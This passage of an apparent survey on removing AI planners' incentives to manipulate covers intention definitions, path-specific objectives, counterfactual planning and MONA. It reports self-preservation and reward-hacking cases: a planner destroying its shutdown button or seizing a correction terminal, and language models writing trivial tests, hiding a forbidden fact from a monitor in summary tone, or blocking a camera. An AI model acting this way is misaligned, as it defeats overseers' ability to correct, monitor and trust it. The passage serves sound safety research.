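The first two concepts miss one variable, bedtime. In this diagram, a recommender that keeps people up late does not benefit from their tiredness, but an effect restriction on bedtime would still forbid it from keeping them up.

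Carey also points out that an impact penalty on changes to X makes X a cause of utility, which gives the planner an instrumental control incentive on a variable it might previously have affected only by accident. The planner now has a reason to hold X near the baseline, so a badly chosen penalty could lead the firm to denounce its own building. Carey thinks this active protection is sometimes what designers want, for instance if a recommender should shield its users from extremist material that other people have posted.

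### Reasons and intentions

In everyday language, an agent that changes something as a means to an end "intends" to change it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention for an agent that maximises expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have acted differently had the action not affected whether that outcome occurred. The definition depends on the agent's utility function and its beliefs, which the paper represents as probabilities over causal models.

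Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this idea. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car. In general, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if guaranteeing them would make some alternative policy π̂ at least as good:

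E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with Y as it would be under π]

The set of outcomes must be one for which no smaller set satisfies the inequality, which excludes irrelevant side effects. The full definition also guarantees the outcomes in as few settings of the noise as possible, so that outcomes that would have happened by luck don't count as intended.

The permit example shows why Y may need more than one member. The bribe is worth 8.5. Doing nothing would be worth 9.5 if the inspector were sure to form the same opinion as after a bribe, so a planner that chooses the bribe over doing nothing intends to change the opinion. The repair is worth 6. It would be worth 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 with the opinion that the bribe produces, or 9 − 1 = 8 with the bribe's lower cost. Either change alone leaves the repair below the bribe, but together they raise it to 8.5, so the opinion and the lower cost are both among the planner's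 reasons for preferring the bribe to the repair.

Carey also asks the reverse question of whether the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative if it lost its effect on X. The answer is yes in this example, because a bribe that didn't change the inspector's opinion would be worth 1, less than the 2 from doing nothing. An instrumental control incentive is less demanding, because it only requires that losing the effect would change utility.

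Ward and colleagues argue that their definition of intention corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Suppose a recommender shows addictive videos to maximise watch time. The best outcome for it is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether this happens. Ward and colleagues read the earlier definition as implying that the recommender intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep. Under their own definition, it intends the user to watch only when its choice of video makes the difference.

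The graphical test for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive, but it uses the planner's own model of the world, which may be wrong. In a philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him that way, because in his model the pedestrian was somebody else. A planner with a poor model of people could likewise manipulate them without intending to, so a rule against intentional influence would cover less than a rule against all influence.

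### Looking for intentions in behaviour

The causal model inside a neural network is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed and, as before, no smaller set of outcomes would suffice. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent behaves optimally under every intervention and departs from its default behaviour only for a strict gain.

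They first apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put a coin directly in front of it, the agent continued to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its behaviour when the coin moved.

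For GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, the intervention was a change to the prompt:

- A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin, subject to allergies. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it intended the user to get medical help.
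- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but kept going when the user mentioned an apple.
- When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys. Once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to bananas, which suggests that it had intended the intermediate step as well.

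A fourth case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, which would put it in the same position as Louis. Or the extra sentence may have changed how much weight GPT-4 gave to avoiding harm, in which case the original translation may have been intentional.

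These examples are illustrations rather than measurements. The translation case shows a general problem, which is that a sentence guaranteeing an outcome also gives the model new information, and the model may respond to that information rather than to the guarantee. To find out whether a planner intends to change an inspector's opinion, a tester would have to guarantee the opinion without revealing anything else that affects the planner's choice.

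### What the path tests leave open

A path test is conclusive only when it finds no path. If it finds one, the incentive exists in some model with that graph, but it may not exist in the planner's actual situation. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. In a detailed graph of the permit example, the building, the newspapers, the inspector's opinion and the permit would all lie on paths from the decision to utility, so the test would mark nearly every variable of interest.

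The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is. Doing so requires U(X_d), which combines the planner's actual decision with the value X would have had under a different one. No experiment can produce both at once, so an estimate depends on further assumptions about the mechanisms. The definitions also concern optimal policies, and a planner that has learned imperfectly may ignore a strong incentive or act on one that doesn't exist in its real situation.

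The results are simplest for a single decision, because when there are several, an incentive at one can depend on the choices made at others. Carey illustrates this with a two-digit combination lock whose code is 9, 9. If the planner has set the first digit to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second. If it has set the first digit to 8, the lock will stay shut whatever it does next, so it has no such incentive. Each incentive concept therefore has four versions, depending on whether the incentive must exist under all policies or only some, and whether all policies count or only optimal ones. The single-decision test can still rule out all four if the other decisions are treated as ordinary variables. A whole policy can also be treated as one decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this loses track of which decision the incentive belongs to.

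The graph also has to be right, and data on how well different policies perform may not show whether it is. Suppose that in one model a decision D is 0 or 1, W copies D, and utility is W + D. A second model omits the arrow from W to utility and sets utility to 2D. Every policy leads to the same results in both models, but the planner has an instrumental control incentive on W only in the first.

Even with a correct account of the world, which variables a planner has reason to control can depend on what the modeller treats as the planner. Carey considers a system that uses Q-learning, which estimates the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the planner is the whole system and its utility is the reward, the action affects the next state and the next state affects the reward, so the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If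 the planner is only the component that picks the highest estimate, its utility depends directly on the action, and the next state is a side effect. The second diagram therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the next state, even though both diagrams describe the same system with the same effects.

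## Planning as if the protected variable could not be changed

Once the designers know that a planner has reason to change a protected variable Z, they can try to remove the reason. One way is to have the planner evaluate its actions in an altered model where nothing it does affects Z. The planner finds the action that does best in this model and carries it out in the real world. The action may still change Z, but the planner gave it no credit for doing so. This method is a means restriction. The main difficulty is deciding what value Z should take in the altered model.

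### A rule for ignoring one channel

Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, imagine a system that maximises a reward signal and could rewrite the program that computes the reward. They want it to pursue the reward while ignoring any effect that travels through the program. Let d and d′ be probability distributions over actions, and let C be the outcome. To score d′ against d:

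- draw an action A from d, then draw Z from P(Z | do(A));
- draw a separate action A′ from d′, then draw C from P(C | do(A′), do(Z)); and
- take the expected utility, v_d(d′) = E[U(C)].

One action determines Z, and an independent one determines everything else. A distribution d over actions is optimal if, when the action that determines Z is drawn from d, no distribution d′ for the other action scores higher than d itself. The planner must therefore choose the best response to a distribution of Z that its own choices produce, so the solution is a fixed point. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists, and a method for finding Nash equilibria can compute it, but the solution may have to be a mixture of actions.

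Taylor and Olah illustrate this with a system that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. If it makes ten paperclips, somebody presses the button. It can also destroy the button first, which leaves time for only nine.

| Action | State of the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 |
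| Make ten paperclips | pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary planner destroys the button and gets 9. Under the rule, no single action is optimal. If the planner shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and with an unpressed button, making ten paperclips would have been better. If it makes ten paperclips, somebody presses the button, and with a pressed button, shutting down would have been better. Pressing the button is worse than shutting down directly, and destroying it is worse than making ten paperclips.

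The only solution is to choose randomly between shutting down and making ten paperclips. If the planner makes paperclips with probability p, the button is pressed with probability p, so shutting down scores 10p and making paperclips scores 10(1 − p), which are equal at p = 1/2. The planner now never tampers with the button, which was the purpose of the rule. But the button is pressed when the planner makes paperclips and not pressed when it shuts down, so whichever action it takes is worthless. The planner therefore gets 0 every time, although the rule gives this random choice a score of 5.

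Longer plans are harder still. Taylor and Olah also describe a ten-step game in which somebody presses the button after the eighth paperclip. If the button is pressed, utility is the number of steps for which the system is shut down. Otherwise, it is the number of paperclips. They proposed making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shutting down, which scores 5 when the chance of a press is treated as fixed. Commenters showed that this was not a solution, because with the same chance of a press, the system could score 6 by making eight paperclips, checking the button, and making two more if nobody had pressed it. One solution is to make no paperclips with probability 4/9, and otherwise to keep making them until somebody presses the button. This policy scores about 5.6, but its expected utility when actually followed is only about 1.1.

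Another commenter showed that the rule also makes the planner ignore useful evidence. Suppose the planner sees the result of a fair coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads, whatever the planner made. In this invented example, a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it is not, and anything else is worth 0. The best policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5. Under the rule, the planner treats the button as an independent draw with probability 1/2, so it ignores the coin and always makes paperclips, for an average of 1.5. The planner could not have influenced the button anyway, so the restriction lowered its average without preventing any manipulation.

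Armstrong's alternative, in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, avoids the fixed point by giving Z a separate distribution that the planner does not optimise. Commenters raised three problems:

- The separate distribution may have little to do with what the planner really does. If it assumes random actions, which would never lead anyone to press the button, the planner will be confident that nobody has pressed it and won't bother to look.
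- If the planner updates the distribution as evidence comes in, it may prefer to turn itself into a planner that never updates.
- The planner could enter a lottery and arrange for somebody to press the button if it loses. Given that nobody has pressed the button, it must have won. If the fixed distribution makes an unpressed button 90% likely, the planner values the plan as if it had at least a 90% chance of winning.

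The lottery trick works only if the planner conditions on the state of the button. Taylor and Olah's rule uses do(Z), and setting the button by intervention is not evidence of who won the lottery.

### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily harm it. Their subtle variables include opinions that nobody should rank, prices that the law protects, and the machinery that delivers the reward. A planner that alters this machinery may escape the penalty for altering it. Designers may also leave a variable out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

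Leaving Z out of the reward does not remove the reason to change it, because Z affects other things that the reward includes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect. The designers choose which arrows in the causal graph may carry the effect of an action. Along those arrows, each mechanism receives the values that its inputs really take. Along the others, it receives the values they would have taken under a default action ā. A path-specific objective is a goal that counts only the effects that travel along the chosen arrows. If the designers cut every route from the action to Z, it becomes

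value of a = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Here Z_ā is the value Z would have had under the default action with the same noise. Everything else responds to a. For a plan with many steps, Z_ā is a sequence of values, and the planner assumes it will follow its current policy at later steps. In the edited graph, no path leads from the decision to Z, so the planner has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

This objective also handles the coin correctly. If the coin lands heads, somebody would press the button under any default action, so the planner makes a paperclip. The planner still uses its information about Z while ignoring its own influence on it.

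Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the natural course of Z.

| Method | What the planner assumes about Z | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | It develops as it would under a trusted policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | It follows a simple rule from its present value | Knowledge of how it usually changes |
| Fixed state | It keeps its present value | A record of its value, and little natural change |

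They consider the policy baseline the most principled option and regard the other two as rules of thumb. In every case, the value assumed for Z must not depend on the planner's action, even indirectly, or the incentive to influence Z returns. If the planner instead used the value Z would take in response to its own policy, it would be optimizing the ordinary objective again.

Planning as if Z were fixed causes a particular problem when Z is a person's preferences and the reward depends on them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who rates posts about conspiracies at 100 when he believes in them and at −100 when he doesn't. Bob stops believing in them if the system leaves him alone, but if he believes in them at the start, a system that judges everything by his initial preferences will keep showing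 him the posts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and found that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Several earlier proposals turn out to be path-specific objectives with different choices of Z and of its natural course.

| Proposal | Protected variable | Natural course |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval: reward the planner for an action other than the one it took | The mechanism that generates the reward | Policy baseline, with a separate draw from the planner's own policy |
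| Counterfactual reward: use the reward function that would have resulted if the planner had not acted | The reward function | Policy baseline |
| Current reward function: judge future states by today's reward function | The reward function | Fixed state |
| Frozen preference model: predict clicks from the user's original opinions | The user's opinions | Fixed state |
| Context swapping: move each recommender to different users at every step | The users' preferences | Roughly a policy baseline |

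Context swapping only weakens the incentive, because each recommender eventually returns to users it has already influenced. Taylor and Olah's rule is the same kind of proposal but mostly concerns single decisions. These proposals all depend on Z being stable, an assumption that Farquhar and colleagues say earlier work had not acknowledged.

### Why experiments cannot settle the value

For a single decision, a planner can estimate the objective from experiments, as long as no hidden cause links Z with the utility:

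E[U(a, Z_ā)] = Σ_z P(z | do(ā)) · E[U | do(a), do(z)]

The first factor comes from trying the default action and recording Z. The second comes from trying action a and looking at the cases where Z equals z. *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) treats this as a bandit problem. Its algorithm finds the action with the best value of this kind at a chosen confidence level, and it uses close to the fewest possible trials when that level is very high. The paper leaves more general paths to future work.

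The method usually fails when there is more than one step. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if the action influences a variable that affects the utility along both a permitted path and a forbidden one. Suppose a building's condition affects both the price at which the firm can later sell it and the inspector's opinion, which the planner must treat as unchanged. The objective combines the price of the building after a repair with the opinion the inspector would have formed without the repair. To estimate this, the planner would have to know how a building's condition with the repair relates to its condition without it. For example, the buildings that fetch a good price after a repair might be the ones that would have passed inspection anyway. An experiment can reveal only one of these two conditions for any given building.

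A simulator avoids this problem by replaying the same noise, as Vaskov and colleagues did. Outside a simulator, a poor estimate may lead the planner to choose badly, but it does not give the planner a reason to control Z as long as the assumed value of Z does not depend on the action.

### Two experiments, and the need for stability

Farquhar and colleagues first tested a planner that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the planner can push them into a river. The person's position is the protected variable, and the planner uses the fixed-state method. The last column of the table subtracts 11 for a push, a penalty that the planners were not given.

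| Planner | Behaviour | Reward | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the planner sometimes pushes the person by accident. The person's present position is then the river, so the planner takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because walking the long way round would no longer help anyone. But the objective also gives the planner no reason to be careful about such accidents or to pull the person out.

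The second experiment simulated recommender systems with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more loyal and used the service more often, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever topics they saw. A population of 20 neural networks learned to predict clicks for 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful, which favoured networks that had made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues protected the users' preferences but not their loyalty, on the grounds that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score that determined which networks to copy, replacing the users' current preferences in three different ways:

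- with the initial preferences (fixed state);
- with the preferences that random recommendations would have produced (policy baseline); or
- with preferences in which each user's favourite topic gains a little at every step (state baseline).

All three versions slowed the drift in preferences over 100 runs, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was about the same as without the restriction, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked good at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the networks more accurate and produced more drift.

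Preferences still drifted under every method, even when the recommendations were random. In this simulation, showing people a topic makes them like it more, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly. With the incentive removed, networks are no longer selected for their influence on users, but good predictions still change users as a side effect.

This is why the method needs Z to be stable as well as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues compare this distinction to one in computer security. Making users type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a repository prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password protects against both. A path-specific objective removes the planner's incentive to change Z deliberately but doesn't prevent accidental changes, so it suits variables that accidents rarely harm. A single counterexample can show that a variable is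 unstable, but evidence of stability is always a matter of degree. They think stability is more plausible for isolated components, such as the implementation of a reward function, and for things that already withstand competing pressures. They also hypothesize that political beliefs are stable, but the simulation cannot support this.

### The permit example with a marked path

In the permit example, suppose the default action is to do nothing, so the inspector's opinion is favourable with probability 0.2. If the planner treats the opinion as fixed at this natural course, every action brings in 10 × 0.2 = 2, minus its cost, so the planner does nothing.

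The designers can instead leave one path open:

repair → condition of the building → inspector's opinion → permit

In the altered model, the opinion depends on the building's actual condition, and on the newspapers and payments as they would have been if the firm had done nothing.

| Action | No restriction | Opinion treated as fixed | Only the path through the building counts |
|---|---|---|---|
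| Repair the fault | 6 | −1 | 6 |
| Bribe the inspector | 8.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Run a press campaign | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The planner chooses the repair, which caps and plain penalties could not make it do at any setting. A penalty that exempts the building could also produce this choice, but only if λ is large enough, while marking a path requires no weight. Protecting the opinion without specifying which influences on it are legitimate rules out the honest action along with the corrupt ones. Marking paths can avoid this problem, but the designers must know which paths are honest, and it doesn't rule out plastering over the crack, because that also influences the opinion through the building.

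The restriction applies only to the planner's reasons. Suppose the press campaign also attracted tenants worth 6 to the firm. With only the path through the building open, the campaign would be worth 0.5 + 6 = 6.5, more than the repair. The planner would run it to attract the tenants, and it would mislead the inspector as much as before.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, encountered the frozen-opinion problem in two small games. In one, a player who is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees the choice before deciding whether to attack. The player gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Without restriction, it always defends, so a weak player passes for a strong one. Removing the path through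 the opponent's decision leaves only the reward of 1 for a suitable action, so the player learns the honest policy.

In the other game, the player knows a number and can earn utility only by influencing how somebody else bets on it. Reporting the number truthfully is usually best, but one time in ten the player can gain more by misreporting it. Removing the path gives every policy the same value, so the player learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a shield, which rejects any new policy it finds to be deceptive. Because the shield blocks only influence that creates false beliefs, it let the player learn the best honest policy in both games. It needed a safe policy to start from, and it checked for deception by testing every possible situation, which is feasible in games this small.

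### When another variable stands in for the protected one

Armstrong and Gorman's objection to the frozen preference model concerns what a planner can learn from data. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. A beginner who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon is worth buying. To stop the game from exploiting this, its designers make it predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons, as if the match had not changed that ranking.

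This works if the game is choosing between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy sword that is no better. The player learns the same thing about swordplay from either match, and only the ranking differs. With the ranking held fixed, the game predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent it picks, so it has no reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy sword.

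If the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace, a player who loses to the mace ranks it higher and also begins to learn how to use one. The planner has to predict what a player with the new knowledge but the old ranking would buy, but it never observes such a player. Its data fit two models equally well, one in which purchases depend on the ranking and one in which they depend on the knowledge. Holding the ranking fixed has the intended effect in the first model and no effect in the second. A planner with the second model will keep matching beginners with mace-wielding opponents, because it predicts purchases from the knowledge, which carries the same information as the ranking.

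Even if a few players have the new knowledge and the old ranking, they may be too unusual to help. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The planner might then base its treatment of everyone on this one customer.

One of the researchers behind the frozen preference model agreed that side effects could remain. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse, because the planner can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The researcher accepted that there might be subtleties. Farquhar and colleagues later treated the objection as closely related to the problem of stability.

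That seems to understate the problem, because a variable can be stable against accidents and still have a close substitute that the planner learns to use. Better data could answer this objection, which is about the planner's model rather than about Z. For example, the designers could teach some beginners to use a mace in a tutorial, without a defeat to change their ranking, and then see what they buy. Without such data, the designers could hold beginners' knowledge of the mace fixed too. But each variable they hold fixed leaves the planner fewer options, and if they fix enough of them, it might as well pick opponents at random.

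The method does better when the planner's model is right. A commenter on the post supposed that a site suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and that a user leaves after not clicking on one. Users click on a post about cats with probability 0.5 and on a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks on a panda post will click on every panda post after it. Five panda posts get an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, against 0.97 for five cat posts, so an ordinary planner shows the panda posts and changes its users' tastes. A planner that treats those tastes as fixed expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows the cat posts. If the site had only panda posts, though, its users' tastes would change whichever ones it chose.

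### Direct and indirect incentives

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies the same approach to a planner whose principal can correct its goal while it runs. Holtman draws one causal diagram for the world in which the planner acts and learns, and another for the "planning world" in which it evaluates its actions. The protected variable is the signal from a terminal through which people can send the planner a new reward function.

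Suppose the current reward function counts paperclips. The planner can make 10 paperclips, or it can use a terminal to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at every step. If the planning world copies the real one, the planner takes over the terminal. The reward is so large that it would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's altered planning world applies the fixed-state method to the principal's instructions. In that world, the current reward function scores all future steps, regardless of any later input. Entering the new function therefore adds no reward, so the planner makes paperclips. When people send a correction, the planner starts using it at the next step.

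Holtman calls a planner indifferent to a variable if replacing that variable's mechanism in the planning world with any other leaves the planner's expected utility unchanged. The planner is indifferent in this sense to the terminal's future signal, but not to the terminal itself, which is made of metal and contains useful parts. A planner built to make paperclips might take the terminal apart for scrap even though it is indifferent to the signal. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and supply cheaper scrap nearby.

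Holtman's design for a stop button has a similar problem. The button has no effect in the planning world, so the planner gains nothing directly by preventing people from pressing it. But it might calculate that threatening people would get it more paperclips, and that blocking access to the button first would make the threats more effective. Holtman therefore distinguishes direct incentives, which the altered planning world removes, from indirect ones, which may remain. In his terms, the design suppresses the planner's incentive to interfere with its own correction, and the remaining incentives need other safeguards.

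Planning in this way can also make the planner wrong about how people will behave. In simulations that Holtman describes, the people in the planning world have a terminal that doesn't work, and they attack the planner because they have no other way to correct it. A planner that expects such an attack may prepare for one, although the real people have a working terminal and no reason to attack. Whenever designers hold a variable fixed in the model, the planner's predictions about anything that depends on that variable may be wrong.

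### Ignoring everything that happens later

So far the designers have had to say which variable or path is off limits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that instead removes the planner's reason to control anything beyond the current step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary learner chooses each action for the sake of all the rewards that follow. Under MONA it maximises only

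immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Any foresight in the planner's training comes from the overseer's predictions, not from the results of its actions. Using the path test for an instrumental control incentive, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues show that an ordinary learner has one on every future state and reward. A MONA learner has one only on the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval.

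They compared the two methods in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that Google released in 2024:

- The model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed. The ordinary learner wrote correct but very simple tests, which made passing easy. MONA earned less of this reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.
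- The model summarised loan applications, leaving out one fact that it was not supposed to use, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The ordinary learner hid the fact in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor did not notice it. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without the fact, and changing the fact did not affect its decisions.
- In a grid world, a planner had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary learner blocked the camera with a box so that it could score twice, and MONA did not.

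*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports grid-world figures from the original team's released data. With a neural-network planner, the ordinary learner blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs and never cheated.

Those results relied on approval from an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath replaced that overseer with a learned predictor of whether an action would lead to good behaviour or to cheating. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. A planner that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to cheat, so these runs are weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

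The approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences. In the loan setting, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tried basing approval on the score a frozen copy of the model received after finishing the task. The model being trained soon learned to pass the forbidden fact to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. A path-specific objective fails for a similar reason if the assumed value of Z depends on the planner's action.

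MONA also does not prevent harm within a single step, or stop a planner from misleading the overseer. It may reduce performance, because the planner learns only those long-term strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. The MONA paper cites a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a mistake but that later proved brilliant. A planner trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In 2025 the paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and favored monitoring them for cheating and correcting it.

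The bribe in the permit example takes a single step, so MONA would choose it if the permit arrived at once and counted as immediate reward. If the permit arrived later, the choice would depend on the overseer. An overseer who credited the repair with 9 and every other action with 2, the value of the permit if the firm does nothing, would give the actions the same values as the marked path (6, 1, 0.5 and 2). But an overseer who predicted how likely each action was to win the permit would credit the bribe with 9.5, and the planner would pay the bribe. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove more generally that MONA learns an optimal policy if approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy. The short horizon prevents the planner from finding its own route to the permit through the inspector's opinion, but the overseer still has to recognise a bribe.

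## Rules of prohibition and permission in planning

Designers who already know that bribery is wrong can write a rule against it and have the planner search only among plans that obey the rule, without relying on an overseer to recognise each bribe. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes such rules precise enough for a machine to check.

### Forbidding an act, a result, or bringing a result about

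The basic operator is O, "it is obligatory that". Two others follow from it:

- p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory: Fp = O¬p.
- p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory: Pp = ¬O¬p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the benchmark system, standard deontic logic, which divides possible worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A proposition p is obligatory (written Op) if it is true in every acceptable world, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. If O(p → q) and Op both hold, so does Oq. Op and O¬p can never both hold. Logical truths also count as obligatory, mostly for convenience.

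In the permit example, p could be an act, "the firm pays the inspector", and forbidding it is an action restriction. It could also be a result, "the inspector's opinion turns favourable". Forbidding that result would again give the planner a reason to denounce its own building, because the opinion turns favourable one time in five even if the firm does nothing. The designers more likely mean that the firm must not make the opinion turn favourable, and to express this they need an operator for agency.

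### Seeing to it that

The logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, describes what an agent brings about through its choices. At each moment an agent has several choices, and each leaves open only some of the ways the world could go on. In deliberative stit, an agent sees to it that p if its choice guarantees p whatever everyone else does, and p was not bound to be true anyway.

The firm chooses a row of the table and the inspector chooses a column at the same time. Each cell gives the value of the permit, if there is one, minus the firm's costs.

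| | Inspector approves | Inspector refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 7 | −3 |
| Bribe the inspector | 9 | −1 |
| Run a press campaign | 8.5 | −1.5 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |

By paying the bribe, the firm sees to it that money changes hands, but not that it gets the permit, because the same row also contains a refusal. Only the inspector can see to it that the firm gets the permit.

*In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) suggests reading a prohibition in this logic as an obligation to refrain. An agent that is forbidden to see to it that Q must see to it that it does not see to it that Q, but it is not obliged to make Q false. On this reading, a firm that must not make the inspector's opinion favourable has no duty to make it unfavourable, so the rule gives the firm no reason to denounce its own building.

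Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, combined stit with deontic logic to separate what an agent ought to do from what ought to be the case. Suppose a gambler can keep $5 or bet it, and the bet returns either $10 or nothing. The best outcome requires betting, but it does not follow that the gambler ought to bet. Horty compares choices by dominance, where one choice is better than another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and sometimes does better. Neither of the gambler's choices dominates the other. In the permit table, doing nothing dominates the other three rows because the table makes the inspector's choice independent of the firm's. The path-specific planner made the same assumption when it treated the opinion as fixed, which left it with nothing to do.

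### Getting somebody else to act

Independence also makes it hard to describe one agent making another do something. For the firm to see to it that the inspector sees to it that the permit is issued, the inspector would have to guarantee the permit in every cell of the firm's row. That row crosses every column of the table, so the permit would be issued in every cell and was bound to be issued anyway. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) uses this result as an axiom, treating a deliberative "i sees to it that j sees to it that p" as a contradiction when i and j are different agents. A prohibition in this form would be useless, because no action could violate it.

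Belnap and Perloff prove a similar result for an older version of stit. They look for other ways to describe such cases, using examples from *The Three Musketeers*. When the Queen orders d'Artagnan to fetch her diamonds, she sees to it that he is obliged to fetch them. When Cardinal Richelieu wants M. Bonacieux to spy on his wife, he sees to it that Bonacieux either agrees or goes back to his cell. Prevention causes no difficulty, because a kidnapper can see to it that somebody does not keep an appointment.

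*A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) proves that letting one agent act before the other isn't enough, though it seems the natural remedy. Suppose the firm's payment today guarantees that the inspector will deliberately approve tomorrow. Approval then happens in every course of events still open tomorrow, so it is bound to happen, and the inspector cannot be seeing to it deliberately.

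They solve this by marking some of an agent's choices as preferred. Agent i influences agent j to do something when i sees to it that, if j makes a preferred choice at the next moment, j will deliberately do it. In their example, a table holds an apple, a banana and a pear, and the second person to choose prefers them in that order. If the first person eats the apple, the second will eat the banana. The second person could still take the pear, so eating the banana is a genuine choice, but the first person has determined what the second will choose.

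This definition covers bribes and threats, which change what another agent prefers to do. It also covers the repair, if the inspector prefers to approve sound buildings. Lorini and Sartor suggest separating permissible from impermissible influence by adding deontic rules, which somebody would still have to write. The definition also requires a guarantee, so the bribe in the permit example, which fails one time in twenty, does not count as influence unless it fails because the inspector sometimes acts against preference.

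### Putting rules into a planner

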